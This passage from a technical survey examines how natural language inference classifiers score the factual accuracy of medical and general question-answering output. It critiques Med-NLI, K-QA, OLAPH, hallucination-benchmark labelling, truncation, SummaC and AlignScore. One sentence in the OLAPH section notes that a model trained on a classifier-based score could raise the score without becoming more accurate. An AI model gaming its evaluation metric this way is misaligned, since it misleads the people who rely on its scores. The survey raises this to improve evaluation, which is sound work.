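The Med-NLI scores may not be averages of the labels. Ji and colleagues define the values 1, 0 and −1 but do not say how they combined them. The scores could instead be the share of answers that SciFive labelled as entailed. In that case, 0.5850 would mean that 58.5% of answers were entailed, and neutral and contradictory answers would count the same. None of the published scores is negative, which is consistent with both readings.

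At the sentence level, an evaluator can either average the scores within each answer and then average across answers, or pool the sentences from all the answers and average once. Pooling gives longer answers more weight. Ji and colleagues do not specify which method they used.

They also write that they compared answers with "the provided context or the reference answer", but they don't say when they used each. This matters on PubMedQA because the context is an abstract and the reference is its conclusion. An answer that correctly describes the study's methods could be entailed by the abstract but neutral against the conclusion.

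It is also unclear which text was the premise. The paper describes the test as whether the generated answer entails the context or the reference, which, read literally, makes the answer the premise. That can hardly be right for a context, since an answer of a few sentences cannot entail a whole abstract, but it could be right for a reference answer. The next section explains how much the direction matters.

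Ji and colleagues mention the pre-training of their classifier, SciFive, but not its fine-tuning. They most likely used Hugging Face's *SciFive-large-Pubmed_PMC-MedNLI*, the fine-tuned version from the previous section, but they do not name it.

Input length could have caused a more serious problem. SciFive was fine-tuned with a limit of 256 tokens for both texts together, and a single PubMed abstract can fill that. If the abstract came first, as the premise, and the scoring program cut off everything beyond the limit, SciFive would have labelled many answers that were missing from its input. T5 models can accept longer inputs, so this may not have happened. Readers can't tell from the paper, so anyone who reuses the score should check for truncation first.

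### Why the two levels disagree

These are the scores for answers that the models gave directly, with the whole-answer score first and the sentence score second:

| Model | PubMedQA | MEDIQA2019 | MASH-QA | MedQuAD | LiveMedQA2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.4684 / 0.5919 | 0.8400 / 0.6330 | 0.8103 / 0.6403 | 0.8411 / 0.6564 | 0.5481 / 0.5212 |
| ChatGPT | 0.5850 / 0.4199 | 0.7467 / 0.5741 | 0.7685 / 0.6425 | 0.8000 / 0.6820 | 0.6442 / 0.4879 |
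| Alpaca-LoRA | 0.0940 / 0.1002 | 0.7226 / 0.6492 | 0.7226 / 0.6492 | 0.8104 / 0.7580 | 0.3365 / 0.2460 |
| MedAlpaca | 0.2050 / 0.2912 | 0.6333 / 0.5329 | 0.5629 / 0.4705 | 0.6634 / 0.5328 | 0.2019 / 0.1765 |
| Robin-medical | 0.2900 / 0.2900 | 0.7200 / 0.7414 | 0.0080 / 0.6378 | 0.0775 / 0.5656 | 0.3077 / 0.6827 |

On PubMedQA, ChatGPT does better than Vicuna at the whole-answer level but worse at the sentence level, so an evaluator's choice between them would depend on the level used.

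Some disagreement is to be expected, because a classifier that applied the definition of entailment strictly would give the whole answer the lowest label among its sentences. Any contradictory sentence would make the answer contradictory, and if there were none, any neutral sentence would make it neutral. An answer with four entailed sentences and one contradictory one would therefore get −1 as a whole, although its sentences average 0.6.

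The whole-answer score should not exceed the sentence score, at least if the sentences are averaged within each answer first, because the lowest of several numbers is never above their average. Vicuna's scores on PubMedQA fit this. But excluding Robin-medical, whose scores have separate problems, the whole-answer score is higher in 17 of the 20 pairs.

The most likely reason is that SciFive labelled long answers by their main point, without checking every statement as strictly. Ji and colleagues print a GPT-4 answer that shows how this could happen. The question was whether the shape of a blockage on a scan can distinguish a loose clot in the carotid artery from plaque, and the reference answer is a qualified yes. GPT-4 first agreed that shape analysis can potentially help, then listed features that have little to do with shape, such as location and the response to contrast dye. A classifier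 that relied on the opening would label the whole answer entailed, even though most of its sentences would be neutral if judged separately.

ChatGPT's answer to the same question began with a remark about being an AI language model and ended by recommending a specialist. No research abstract supports sentences like these, and Ji and colleagues observe that ChatGPT wrote more general sentences than Vicuna. Such sentences probably explain part of ChatGPT's low sentence score on PubMedQA. Splitting the answers into sentences may also have lowered the score, because a sentence that starts with "this" or "it" can lose its meaning when the classifier reads it alone. If Ji and colleagues pooled the sentences from all the answers, a few long and poorly supported answers could have lowered it further.

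### The score beside human ratings

Ji and colleagues built the score to test a method for reducing hallucination called self-reflection. The model first writes background knowledge for the question. A scoring step rates how factual this text is, and the model rewrites it if the rating is too low. The model then answers the question from this text and revises the answer until it passes a consistency test called CTRLEval. Each stage usually allows up to three rounds.

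The last step, named "question-entailment", decides whether to accept the answer or start again. It turns the question and the answer into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and requires a similarity of at least 0.8. Despite its name, the step does not use NLI. It can catch an answer about vitamin C when the question was about heart surgery. It is poorly suited to distinguishing "Noonan syndrome is inherited" from "Noonan syndrome is not inherited", because both are very close to the question.

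Med-NLI is a more independent measure than CTRLEval, which Ji and colleagues use both inside the loop and to evaluate the results. The loop does not use Med-NLI, so the method could not push answers directly towards a higher Med-NLI score.

Some of the printed examples also show a real improvement that NLI should detect. Asked whether carbon dioxide in the breath of very small premature babies tracks the level in their blood, Vicuna first answered that it may not be a reliable indicator. With self-reflection, it answered that the two are positively correlated, which agrees with the reference. Across PubMedQA, word overlap changed little. Vicuna's unigram F1, which measures shared single words on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 15.51 to 16.95.

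Ji and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for the human ratings. Three workers judged each answer, and the Vicuna sample had 50 answers with self-reflection and 50 without. The workers marked a whole answer as tangential if it was on topic but did not answer the question. They marked a single sentence as fact-inconsistent if it contradicted the reference material or if they could not verify it, so this label combines the NLI categories of contradictory and neutral.

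| Measure on PubMedQA | Vicuna, direct | Vicuna, self-reflection | ChatGPT, direct | ChatGPT, self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-NLI, whole answer | 0.4684 | 0.6380 | 0.5850 | 0.6824 |
| Med-NLI, sentence | 0.5919 | 0.6326 | 0.4199 | 0.6598 |
| Fact-inconsistent sentences | 8.69% | 7.38% | 8.06% | 6.33% |
| Tangential answers | 6.04% | 2.00% | 18.00% | 17.33% |

Every measure improves for both models, but the amounts vary widely. Vicuna's whole-answer score rises by more than a third, while its share of fact-inconsistent sentences falls by only 1.31 percentage points.

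ChatGPT's sentence scores are easier to compare with the workers' judgments, because the workers also judged sentences. Its Med-NLI score rises by 0.24, while its share of fact-inconsistent sentences falls by 1.73 percentage points. Even if all of those sentences had changed from contradictory to entailed, the average label would have risen by only about 0.035. Unless the workers' small sample was unusual, most of the increase must come from sentences that they had not faulted. These could be general remarks that make no factual claim, or true statements that the trusted text does not contain. The workers could also consult Wikipedia passages and a medical wiki, so they could accept a true sentence that SciFive would have to label neutral.

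The ratings of the direct answers support the same conclusion. Workers judged that Vicuna and ChatGPT made unsupported statements about equally often (8.69% and 8.06%), but the two models' Med-NLI sentence scores differ by 0.17.

The human ratings also have weaknesses. The workers needed a good record on the platform but no medical training. They still agreed with each other fairly well, with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, above 0.7 for facts and above 0.8 for the other ratings. The samples were also small. Vicuna's fall in tangential answers from 6.04% to 2.00% matches a fall from nine ratings out of 149 to three out of 150. Since each answer got three ratings, a difference of two answers could produce that fall.

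Ji and colleagues conclude that the human ratings align with the automatic scores, and they do align in direction. But the paper gives only averages for each system. It does not report whether SciFive and the workers agreed on individual sentences, which an evaluator would need to know before replacing one with the other.

Ji and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, and the results show how much can depend on the level. The feedback to the model normally identifies the quality that needs work, such as factuality, and gives the numerical score.

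| Version, on PubMedQA | Vicuna, whole / sentence | ChatGPT, whole / sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.6380 / 0.6326 | 0.6824 / 0.6598 |
| Feedback does not name the quality | 0.4940 / 0.6276 | 0.5520 / 0.6373 |
| Feedback does not give the score | 0.6320 / 0.5915 | 0.6708 / 0.5989 |
| No scoring or rewriting | 0.4520 / 0.5799 | 0.5180 / 0.5942 |

Naming the quality greatly affects the whole-answer score, while giving the number hardly affects it. The number matters more for the sentence-level score. Both models show this pattern, so it is probably not just noise, but the paper does not explain it. Without rewriting, both models also score lower on whole answers than when they answered directly, so writing out background knowledge apparently did not help by that measure until the model revised it.

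### Scores that do not fit the answers

Robin-medical's answers were so poor that Ji and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments. When asked who can get eczema, it produced a multiple-choice list ("All", "10%", "20%", "30%") and picked the first option. Its unigram F1 on MEDIQA2019 was 1.96.

Yet its whole-answer Med-NLI score on MEDIQA2019 is 0.7200, the same as MedAlpaca's with self-reflection. Its sentence score on that dataset is 0.7414, the highest of any system; ChatGPT with self-reflection scores 0.7180. It also has the highest sentence score on LiveMedQA2017.

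Low word overlap does not prove that an answer is wrong. But if the eczema answer is typical, many of Robin-medical's sentences would have been fragments, such as a list of percentages. These make no clear claim and should be labeled neutral, which would put the score near zero. SciFive was trained on well-formed sentences about patients and must label every input, so it may have labeled many of the fragments as entailed.

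On MASH-QA, Robin-medical scores 0.0080 for whole answers and 0.6378 for sentences. MedQuAD shows a similar gap. If the scores are averages of labels, 0.0080 could mean that nearly every answer was neutral, or that entailed and contradictory answers almost cancelled out. If they are the proportion of texts entailed, only 0.8% of whole answers were entailed, compared with about 64% of sentences. Neither interpretation explains why the same model scores so high on whole answers in MEDIQA2019. An evaluator would have to read the answers alongside their labels before using scores like these.

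Alpaca-LoRA's scores seem to include a copying error. Its direct answers have the same two scores, 0.7226 and 0.6492, on both MEDIQA2019 and MASH-QA, while its other metrics differ between the datasets. Two experiments are very unlikely to match to four decimal places at both levels.

The MEDIQA2019 entry appears to be the wrong one. Whole-number labels on 150 answers would average to a multiple of 1/150, and the other eight whole-answer scores on MEDIQA2019 all fit this after rounding. For instance, 0.8933 is 134/150. But 108/150 is 0.7200 and 109/150 is 0.7267, so no set of 150 labels gives 0.7226. The scores probably belong to MASH-QA, and Alpaca-LoRA's apparent gain from self-reflection on MEDIQA2019, from 0.7226 to 0.8400, has no reliable baseline.

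The same calculation shows roughly how small some of the samples were. On LiveMedQA2017, all nine whole-answer scores fit a total of 104 answers. ChatGPT's rise there from 0.6442 to 0.8462 therefore corresponds to only 21 answers moving from neutral to entailed, or fewer if some had been contradictory.

### What later studies add

Med-NLI does not seem to have become widely used as a standalone metric. The self-reflection method has attracted more attention. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and reported that self-reflection frameworks, the category that includes Ji and colleagues' method, reduced hallucinations by 20–35%. The review did not pool the studies statistically because their outcomes and metrics differed too much. Such a figure depends heavily on the measure used. In Ji and colleagues' human ratings, fact-inconsistent sentences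 fell in relative terms by 15% for Vicuna and 21% for ChatGPT, while Vicuna's whole-answer Med-NLI score rose by 36%.

A more recent experiment gives some reason to doubt that self-reflection makes answers more accurate. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reviewed their own reasoning on multiple-choice questions and revised it if they found a mistake. Accuracy rose modestly on MedQA, an exam-style dataset, but on PubMedQA the benefit was limited or negative. Unlike Ji and colleagues' method, this procedure has no separate scoring step, and the models pick from fixed options, which makes accuracy easy to measure without a classifier.

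The closest thing to an outside test of the score is Wang and colleagues' comparison in the previous section, where SciFive agreed only weakly with doctors. That comparison tested the classifier, not the Med-NLI score. Averaging over many answers can partly cancel out random errors in single labels, but not systematic ones. If SciFive tends to accept malformed fragments, as Robin-medical's results suggest, a larger sample would make the score look more precise without correcting the error.

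## Choosing the premise, the direction and the wording

One text can entail another without being entailed by it, so swapping the premise and the hypothesis changes the test, even with the same texts and classifier. Published evaluations don't always state which text was the premise, and the Med-NLI score is one example.

If the answer contradicts the reference, the reference also contradicts the answer, so swapping the two texts should not change a "contradictory" label. Swapping them can change which of the remaining pairs count as entailed and which as neutral.

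### One answer in every direction

Suppose the question is "What causes scurvy?" and the evaluator has two trusted texts:

- Context: "Scurvy results from too little vitamin C and was once common on long voyages. In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind found that oranges and lemons cured it."
- Reference answer: "A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy."

A model answers: "A lack of vitamin C causes scurvy. James Lind found in 1747 that citrus fruit cured it." The table compares this correct answer with a copy that gives the year as 1847.

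| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer with 1747 | Answer with 1847 | What the pairing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Answer | Entailed | Contradictory | Whether the source supports the answer |
| Reference | Answer | Neutral | Neutral | Whether the answer stays within the reference |
| Answer | Reference | Entailed | Entailed | Whether the answer covers the reference |
| Each in turn | The other | Not equivalent | Not equivalent | Whether the two have the same content |

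Only the context check distinguishes the true date from the false one. With the reference as premise, "neutral" is the right label for both answers, because the reference does not mention Lind, so an evaluator who counts neutral as a failure penalises both equally. With the answer as premise, adding material to the answer can't stop it from entailing the reference, so the false date passes.

The two-way test rejects both answers because each has an extra sentence. It suits translations and single-fact questions better than questions that invite an explanation. Keeping the two labels separate is also useful, since "not equivalent" could mean that the answer added something, left something out, or both.

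Evaluators often describe the two directions as precision and recall. In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) apply both to explanations of why a shopper might like a product. They split the generated text into n statements and the reference into m statements, then compare them in pairs:

- precision = (1/n) × the sum, over the generated statements, of each one's highest entailment score against any reference statement
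- recall = (1/m) × the sum, over the reference statements, of each one's highest entailment score against any generated statement

The scurvy answer has two statements and its reference has one. If a supported statement scores 1 and an unsupported one scores 0, precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. Both versions of the answer get these scores, so precision against a short reference does not measure truth. The formulas also take only the best single match, so a statement that is supported only by two reference statements together would score too low.

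*Empathy by Design*, the study of answers for caregivers, uses the reference as premise and measures factual correctness by the average entailment score. In this direction the score can't detect omissions, although the paper lists them among the faults it can detect. The reference still entails an answer that repeats only half of it. Fine-tuning raised the score of one model, Mistral-7B, from 0.793 to 0.874. The fine-tuning data favoured answers written to a limit of 100 tokens over those written to a limit of 200. If the model learned to write shorter answers, part of the gain could come from saying less rather than from making fewer errors.

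### K-QA: the answer as premise

Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, wanted to know whether medical answers include what a patient needs to hear, so they made the answer the premise. They collected 1,212 questions that patients had asked doctors on K Health, an online clinical service. Physicians spent about 400 hours writing answers to 201 of them. Other doctors then divided these answers into 1,589 short statements and marked 892 as "must have" and the other 697 as "nice to have". Each statement serves as a hypothesis, and the researchers compute two measures from the labels:

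- comprehensiveness = (must-have statements that the answer entails) / (all must-have statements)
- hallucination rate = the number of reference statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts

One question was about combining Buspar, a drug for anxiety, with Zoloft, an antidepressant. The physician stated that the combination may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. The model's answer was that there are no known major interactions. It contradicts one reference statement, so its hallucination rate is 1. It entails none of the must-have statements, so its comprehensiveness is 0.

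The hallucination rate counts the reference statements that an answer contradicts, not the false statements it makes. So if the model had also invented a dose that the physician never mentioned, the count would still be 1. Manes and colleagues point out that an empty answer gets a perfect score because it contradicts nothing. The measure is therefore only useful alongside comprehensiveness.

Comprehensiveness has the opposite bias, because a longer answer has more chances to cover something. When the researchers told GPT-4 to include relevant extra information and gave it three sample answers, its comprehensiveness rose from 57.5% to 67.7%, and its average answer length doubled from 63 to 133 words. Its hallucination rate rose only slightly, from 23.9 to 25.4, apparently counted per 100 answers. Length alone was not enough, though, since Google's Bard averaged 242 words and reached 62.5%.

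Manes and colleagues used GPT-4 as the classifier, with worked examples in its prompt. To test it, they had three physicians label 50 question-answer pairs containing 402 statements. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' majority label 83.0% of the time, while any two physicians agreed 83.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 performs comparably to human annotators.

These two percentages are not directly comparable. A physician's own vote helps to decide the majority, so each physician matches the majority more often than they match a colleague. If the three never chose three different labels, a physician would match the majority about 92% of the time. GPT-4's agreement is still respectable, but the figures don't show that it was as reliable as one of the physicians.

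The wording of the reference statements also affects the score. For high blood pressure in people with diabetes, the physician recommended either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two kinds of blood-pressure drug, but not both. The doctors kept this as one statement, with "but not both" included. If they had split it into "ACE inhibitors are recommended" and "ARBs are recommended", an answer that advised taking both together would have entailed each statement and received full marks.

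### The same measures with a small classifier

*OLAPH* applies K-QA's two measures to nearly 5,000 patient questions, using a BioBERT classifier instead of a large language model. Its hallucination score is the share of statements that are contradicted, rather than their number. This makes its datasets easier to compare, because K-QA answers have about eight statements each and MedicationQA answers have about five. GPT-4 wrote the statements for most of the questions, as well as the reference answers where no expert answer existed.

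The researchers subtract the hallucination share from comprehensiveness to get a single "factuality" score. They use this score, along with word overlap and similarity metrics, to train models. A model writes six answers to a question, the metrics rank them, and training pushes the model towards the higher-ranked ones. After one round, the factuality score of BioMistral, a small medical model, rose from −26.0 to 51.1 on the physician-written K-QA answers.

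The low starting score is a reason to check the classifier. Comprehensiveness can't be negative, so if the published score is the plain difference, BioBERT must have labelled at least 26% of the reference statements as contradicted by BioMistral's answers, and at least 74% on MedicationQA, where the model started at −74.2. A poor answer usually leaves things out or goes off topic, which should produce neutral labels. In Manes and colleagues' own results, the worst model contradicted only about 7% of the statements, based on 56.7 contradictions per 100 answers. That was a different model, but BioBERT probably labelled many irrelevant answers as contradictory.

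A model trained on such a score could learn to raise the classifier's score without becoming more accurate. The researchers therefore also used FActScore, which splits an answer into facts and checks whether a source supports each one. Training did not use FActScore, but it rose too, which is better evidence of improved accuracy than the factuality score alone.

### Putting the question back into the answer

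"Yes, in most cases" makes no claim that a source could support or contradict. The claim only appears when the evaluator combines the answer with its question:

| Question | Answer | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does ringworm itch? | Yes, in most cases. | Ringworm itches in most cases. |
| Is it safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin? | No. | It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin. |
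| Who found that citrus fruit cures scurvy? | James Lind. | James Lind found that citrus fruit cures scurvy. |

For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator rewrites the question as a statement, negates it if the answer is no, and keeps any qualification. For other questions, the answer takes the place of the question word. Demszky, Guu and Liang automated this conversion in 2018 to turn question-answering datasets into NLI datasets, and Chen, Choi and Durrett used it in 2021 to check the output of question-answering systems. A language model can now do the rewriting from a short instruction.

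The rewriting can change what the check tests. If it drops "in most cases", the hypothesis becomes a stronger claim than the answer made. It can also add details from the question. In one K-QA question, a healthy young adult flying to Brazil next month asks which vaccinations to get. If the hypothesis includes "next month", a strict classifier could label a correct recommendation neutral, because no vaccine guideline mentions that detail. Manes and colleagues told their doctors to leave such details out and write only that yellow fever vaccination is recommended before travelling to Brazil.

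A short reference answer needs the same treatment. "Paris" on its own does not entail "The capital of France is Paris", because it does not include the question that Paris answers.

A classifier like SciFive accepts only a premise and a hypothesis, so the evaluator has to merge the question and answer first. A language model can take the question as a third text, as GPT-4 did in K-QA. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this second approach. In its example, the premise is "Jack is working in the park" and the hypothesis is "Jack is sleeping in the park". The sentences as a whole contradict each other, but with the question "Where is Jack?" the label becomes "entailed", because both place him in the park.

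GPT-4o converted four existing datasets into 21,655 examples, each with two texts, a question and a label. Five models from OpenAI and Google then labelled the examples with and without the question. The table gives the models' average balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores about 50%. In the last column, a model answered the question from each text separately, then compared the two answers without seeing the texts or the question.

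| Texts compared | With the question | Without it | Short answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions (SNLI) | 69.2% | 54.6% | 67.3% |
| Pairs of retrieved passages (RobustQA) | 64.8% | 57.8% | 63.1% |
| Answers and their sources (RAGTruth) | 72.6% | 67.8% | 58.8% |
| Generated biographies and Wikipedia (FActScore) | 79.8% | 59.5% | 73.6% |

Including the question helps most when the texts cover many things besides the point at issue. Each pair of biographies, for example, comes with 28 questions on average, and the label can differ from one question to the next. The gain is under five points on RAGTruth, the dataset closest to an ordinary answer check, because the answer is already about the question. When the researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, they found 76% to 94% correct, depending on the dataset.

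Comparing short answers can fail when they describe the same person or thing differently. If one text yields "the only girl in the class" and the other yields "Charlotte", a reader can't tell from those phrases alone that they refer to the same person. Canby and colleagues' results suggest keeping the full texts, especially for open-ended questions like those in RAGTruth.

Adding the question also narrows the check. If the question is "Where is Jack?", the label does not reflect the disagreement over whether he is working or asleep. If a patient asks about a drug's side effects and the answer also includes a wrong dose, a check limited to the question could miss that error. To catch such errors, an evaluator needs to test the rest of the answer too.

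### Absent from the reference or contradicted by it

Researchers who build hallucination detectors need answers that already have a label, and they often get the labels by comparing each answer with a short reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested how well this works. They distinguish two rules for calling an answer a hallucination:

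- Faithfulness rule: the reference fails to support at least one claim in the answer.
- Factual rule: the reference contradicts at least one claim, or at least one specific claim, such as a date or a name, is false.

The two rules agree on a correct answer with nothing added, on a wrong answer, and on a correct answer with a false detail. They differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference leaves out, such as the scurvy answer with the right date. The faithfulness rule counts that answer as a hallucination.

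The researchers took 300 questions from three general-knowledge datasets and had three small open models answer each one, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them by the factual rule, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia and other public sources if the reference did not settle a claim. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3%, a kappa of 0.81. The first annotator accepted 499 answers and marked 401 as hallucinations.

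Valjakka and colleagues then compared these labels with those of an NLI classifier and seven language models. The classifier was a large T5 model, with the reference as premise and the answer as hypothesis. The language models got one prompt for each rule. The table adds up the errors for the classifier and four of the language models:

| Check | Accepted answers it flagged (of 499) | Hallucinations it missed (of 401) |
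|---|---|---|
| T5 classifier | 468 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness rule | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4, factual rule | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness rule | 255 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini, factual rule | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness rule | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual rule | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B, faithfulness rule | 216 | 108 |
| Llama-3-8B, factual rule | 26 | 260 |

The T5 classifier flagged 94% of the answers that the annotator had accepted. Valjakka and colleagues attribute this to the faithfulness rule, which strict entailment applies automatically. Short references may be another cause. The paper describes the premise as the reference alone, and many references in such datasets are just a name or a date. If the researchers did not combine the reference with the question, the classifier had to decide whether a whole sentence follows from a word like "Paris". Lowering the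 entailment probability needed to accept an answer from the usual 0.5 to 0.01 raised the kappa with the annotator only from about 0.05 or less to between 0.22 and 0.40.

The prompts for the two rules also differed in length and layout, so the researchers tested a short and a long prompt for each rule with GPT-5-mini. With the factual rule, kappa was 0.71 for the short prompt and 0.74 for the long one. With the faithfulness rule, it was 0.41 for the short prompt and 0.31 for the long one. The rule therefore mattered far more than the detail of the instructions. In another experiment, they removed the additional material from a set of answers. The share of accepted answers that the faithfulness prompt flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so additions account for more than half of these errors.

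The table can't be used to rank the judges, because nobody labelled the answers by the faithfulness rule. The 381 answers that GPT-5.4 flagged may well contain claims that the reference does not support. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged far fewer with the same prompt. Its verdicts better match whether the answers are true, but it may have applied the stated rule less strictly. An evaluator checking discharge summaries against patient records might prefer GPT-5.4's behaviour.

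The factual prompt also tests what the judge knows. The judge must decide whether a detail is false, often from memory alone, whereas the faithfulness prompt forbids outside knowledge. All the judges missed more hallucinations with the factual prompt than with the faithfulness prompt in the table, and Llama-3-8B missed 260 of 401. It could follow the factual rule, since it had passed six simple test cases, including a correct answer with a true addition, but it probably did not know enough to recognise many of the false details.

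An evaluator with a three-label classifier can instead count only contradictions as errors. True additions then pass without outside knowledge, but so do false ones that the reference does not mention. K-QA's hallucination rate has the same tradeoff.

The results come from short references and fairly short answers, and 258 of the 900 answers stopped mid-text at the length limit. Longer answers were harder to judge. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Medical answers are often longer than 96 tokens.

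### Matching the pairing to the purpose

The evaluator should decide which failure matters, then choose the pairing that can detect it:

| What the evaluator wants to know | Premise | Hypothesis | Label to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source support the answer? | Context | Answer | Entailed |
| Does the answer include the essential points? | Answer | Each essential reference statement | Entailed |
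| Does the answer conflict with the accepted one? | Reference | Answer | Contradictory |
| Do the answer and the reference have the same content? | Each in turn | The other | Entailed both ways |
| Are the answer's additions true? | A trusted source that covers them | Each addition | Entailed |

Many evaluations need two of these. For advice to patients, it is sensible to combine the context check for support with the check for essential points, because the context check can't detect omissions and the essential-points check can't detect false additions. A short reference answer can't settle the last row. If no source covers the additions, a person or a language model has to judge them from outside knowledge, and the evaluator should report that result separately from the entailment scores.

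## Splitting long texts and combining the labels

Most NLI classifiers were trained on pairs of single sentences. *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that premises average 17 tokens in SNLI and 28 in MultiNLI, while the contracts in one of its tests average about 2,400.

A classifier can make serious errors when it is given two long texts whole. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) show a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is not supported by the article. A good classifier, given the full article and summary, put the probability that the article entails the summary at 0.91. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which an off-the-shelf classifier separated consistent from inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

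Evaluators therefore split the texts, classify the pieces and combine the results. Splitting and combining both introduce errors that the classifier alone would not make.

### When the answer never reaches the classifier

A trained classifier accepts a limited number of tokens, often 512 (SciFive's fine-tuning used 256), and the software around it may drop everything past the limit. The premise usually comes first, so if it has 600 tokens and the limit is 512, this truncation removes the whole hypothesis. The classifier still outputs a label, which is the same for every answer checked against that source.

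The output looks normal even when the answer is missing from the input, so an evaluator has to test for this. The simplest way is to run the model twice on a long source, once with the real answer and once with an absurd one. If the probabilities match to the last decimal place, the answer was not in the input.

Schuster and colleagues put the hypothesis first in their input, and some software can be set to shorten only the premise. Both methods keep the whole hypothesis and cut the end of the source when the input is too long, so an answer that rests on the last page can be labeled neutral. With short hypotheses, Schuster and colleagues' classifier worked well on premises much longer than those it was trained on, but it did sharply worse near the input limit. How much the missing text matters depends on the document. For example, news articles put the main facts first, but discharge summaries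 often leave the follow-up plan until the end.

Truncation can also harm a classifier's training. If an example is labeled "entailed" but the supporting sentence lies past the limit, the classifier learns to accept unsupported claims. For this reason, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, kept only training examples with contexts under 512 tokens.

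### SummaC: every sentence against every sentence

Laban and colleagues avoid long inputs by splitting both texts into sentences. Their method, SummaC, has three steps:

1. Classify every context sentence against every answer sentence and record the probability of entailment.
2. For each answer sentence, keep the highest probability.
3. Average these highest probabilities.

Suppose the context and the answer are about a patient called Mr Shah. The context has three sentences and the answer has two, which makes six pairs. The probabilities are illustrative.

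| Context sentence | "Mr Shah had pneumonia." | "He went home on 21 March." |
|---|---|---|
| "Mr Shah came to hospital with pneumonia." | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| "He took amoxicillin for seven days." | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "He went home on 12 March." | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Highest in the column | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The score is (0.97 + 0.03) / 2, or 0.50. The columns are more informative than the score because they show which sentence failed and which context sentence came closest to supporting it.

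Taking the highest probability makes sense because a claim needs only one supporting sentence, but it also means that a single false match can make an unsupported claim look supported. If each irrelevant context sentence had a 1% chance of looking like support, independently of the others, an unsupported claim would find at least one false match in a 100-sentence record 63% of the time.

A second version of SummaC uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges, and a small layer trained on 10,000 synthetic examples converts the counts into one number. This version still averages the numbers over the answer's sentences.

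Laban and colleagues tested both versions on six datasets of news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. A classifier given the whole article and summary at once scored 61.3%, and the best earlier method, which generates questions and compares the answers, scored 69.4%. The version of SummaC that uses the highest probability scored 72.1%, and the version with the trained layer scored 74.4%. SummaC processed about 430 documents a minute, compared with 6,200 for the whole-text classifier, because an article of 33 sentences and a summary of three need about 100 classifications.

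A further experiment in the same paper suggests that splitting does not account for the whole gain. Laban and colleagues varied the size of the pieces for two classifiers. One was trained on MultiNLI alone, and the other was a different model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset in which small edits to Wikipedia sentences change whether they support a claim. The table gives balanced accuracy for the version without the trained layer.

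| Context split into | Answer split into | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Pairs of sentences | Sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |
| Sentences | Not split | 58.7% | 68.4% |

Splitting both texts raised the weaker classifier's score by 14 points but didn't improve the better one's. The better classifier scored highest when the context was left whole and only the answer was split. Splitting only the context, as in the last row, is best avoided because a single context sentence can rarely support a whole answer.

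### Support spread over several sentences

Suppose the answer about Mr Shah also states that an antibiotic treated his pneumonia. The context supports this, but only if the reader combines the sentence about pneumonia with the one about amoxicillin. Pairing each sentence separately with the statement might give scores of 0.20 and 0.35, so SummaC would keep the higher score, 0.35, even though the statement is supported. If the evaluator joined the two context sentences into one premise, the classifier could label the statement entailed.

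AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) splits the context into larger chunks of about 350 tokens, roughly a dozen sentences, so the classifier usually receives facts from neighbouring sentences together. It scores each answer sentence against each chunk, then, like SummaC, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages these scores. The classifier still does not receive facts from different pages together, and a chunk boundary can separate neighbouring sentences unless the chunks overlap.

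Wang, Kulkarni and Qi compared the two methods on five of SummaC's six datasets. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a consistent summary scores higher than an inconsistent one. AlignScore reached 82.9% and SummaC 80.5%. The gap was much wider on SummEdits, a set of summaries into which a language model had inserted errors, where AlignScore reached 80.6% and SummaC 59.6%. Chunk size can't explain all of the difference, because AlignScore's classifier had also been trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task. Wang and colleagues raised the score on the five datasets from 82.9% to 87.6% by keeping the same chunking but using a different base model and about a tenth as much data, which was more carefully cleaned.

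The other remedy is to pick out the relevant sentences and classify them together. Schuster and colleagues do this with a T5 classifier called SENTLI, which first scores every context sentence against the hypothesis. Their method then joins the sentences with the strongest entailment scores and those with the strongest contradiction scores into a short premise, and SENTLI classifies the hypothesis against it. This puts evidence for and against the hypothesis in the same input.

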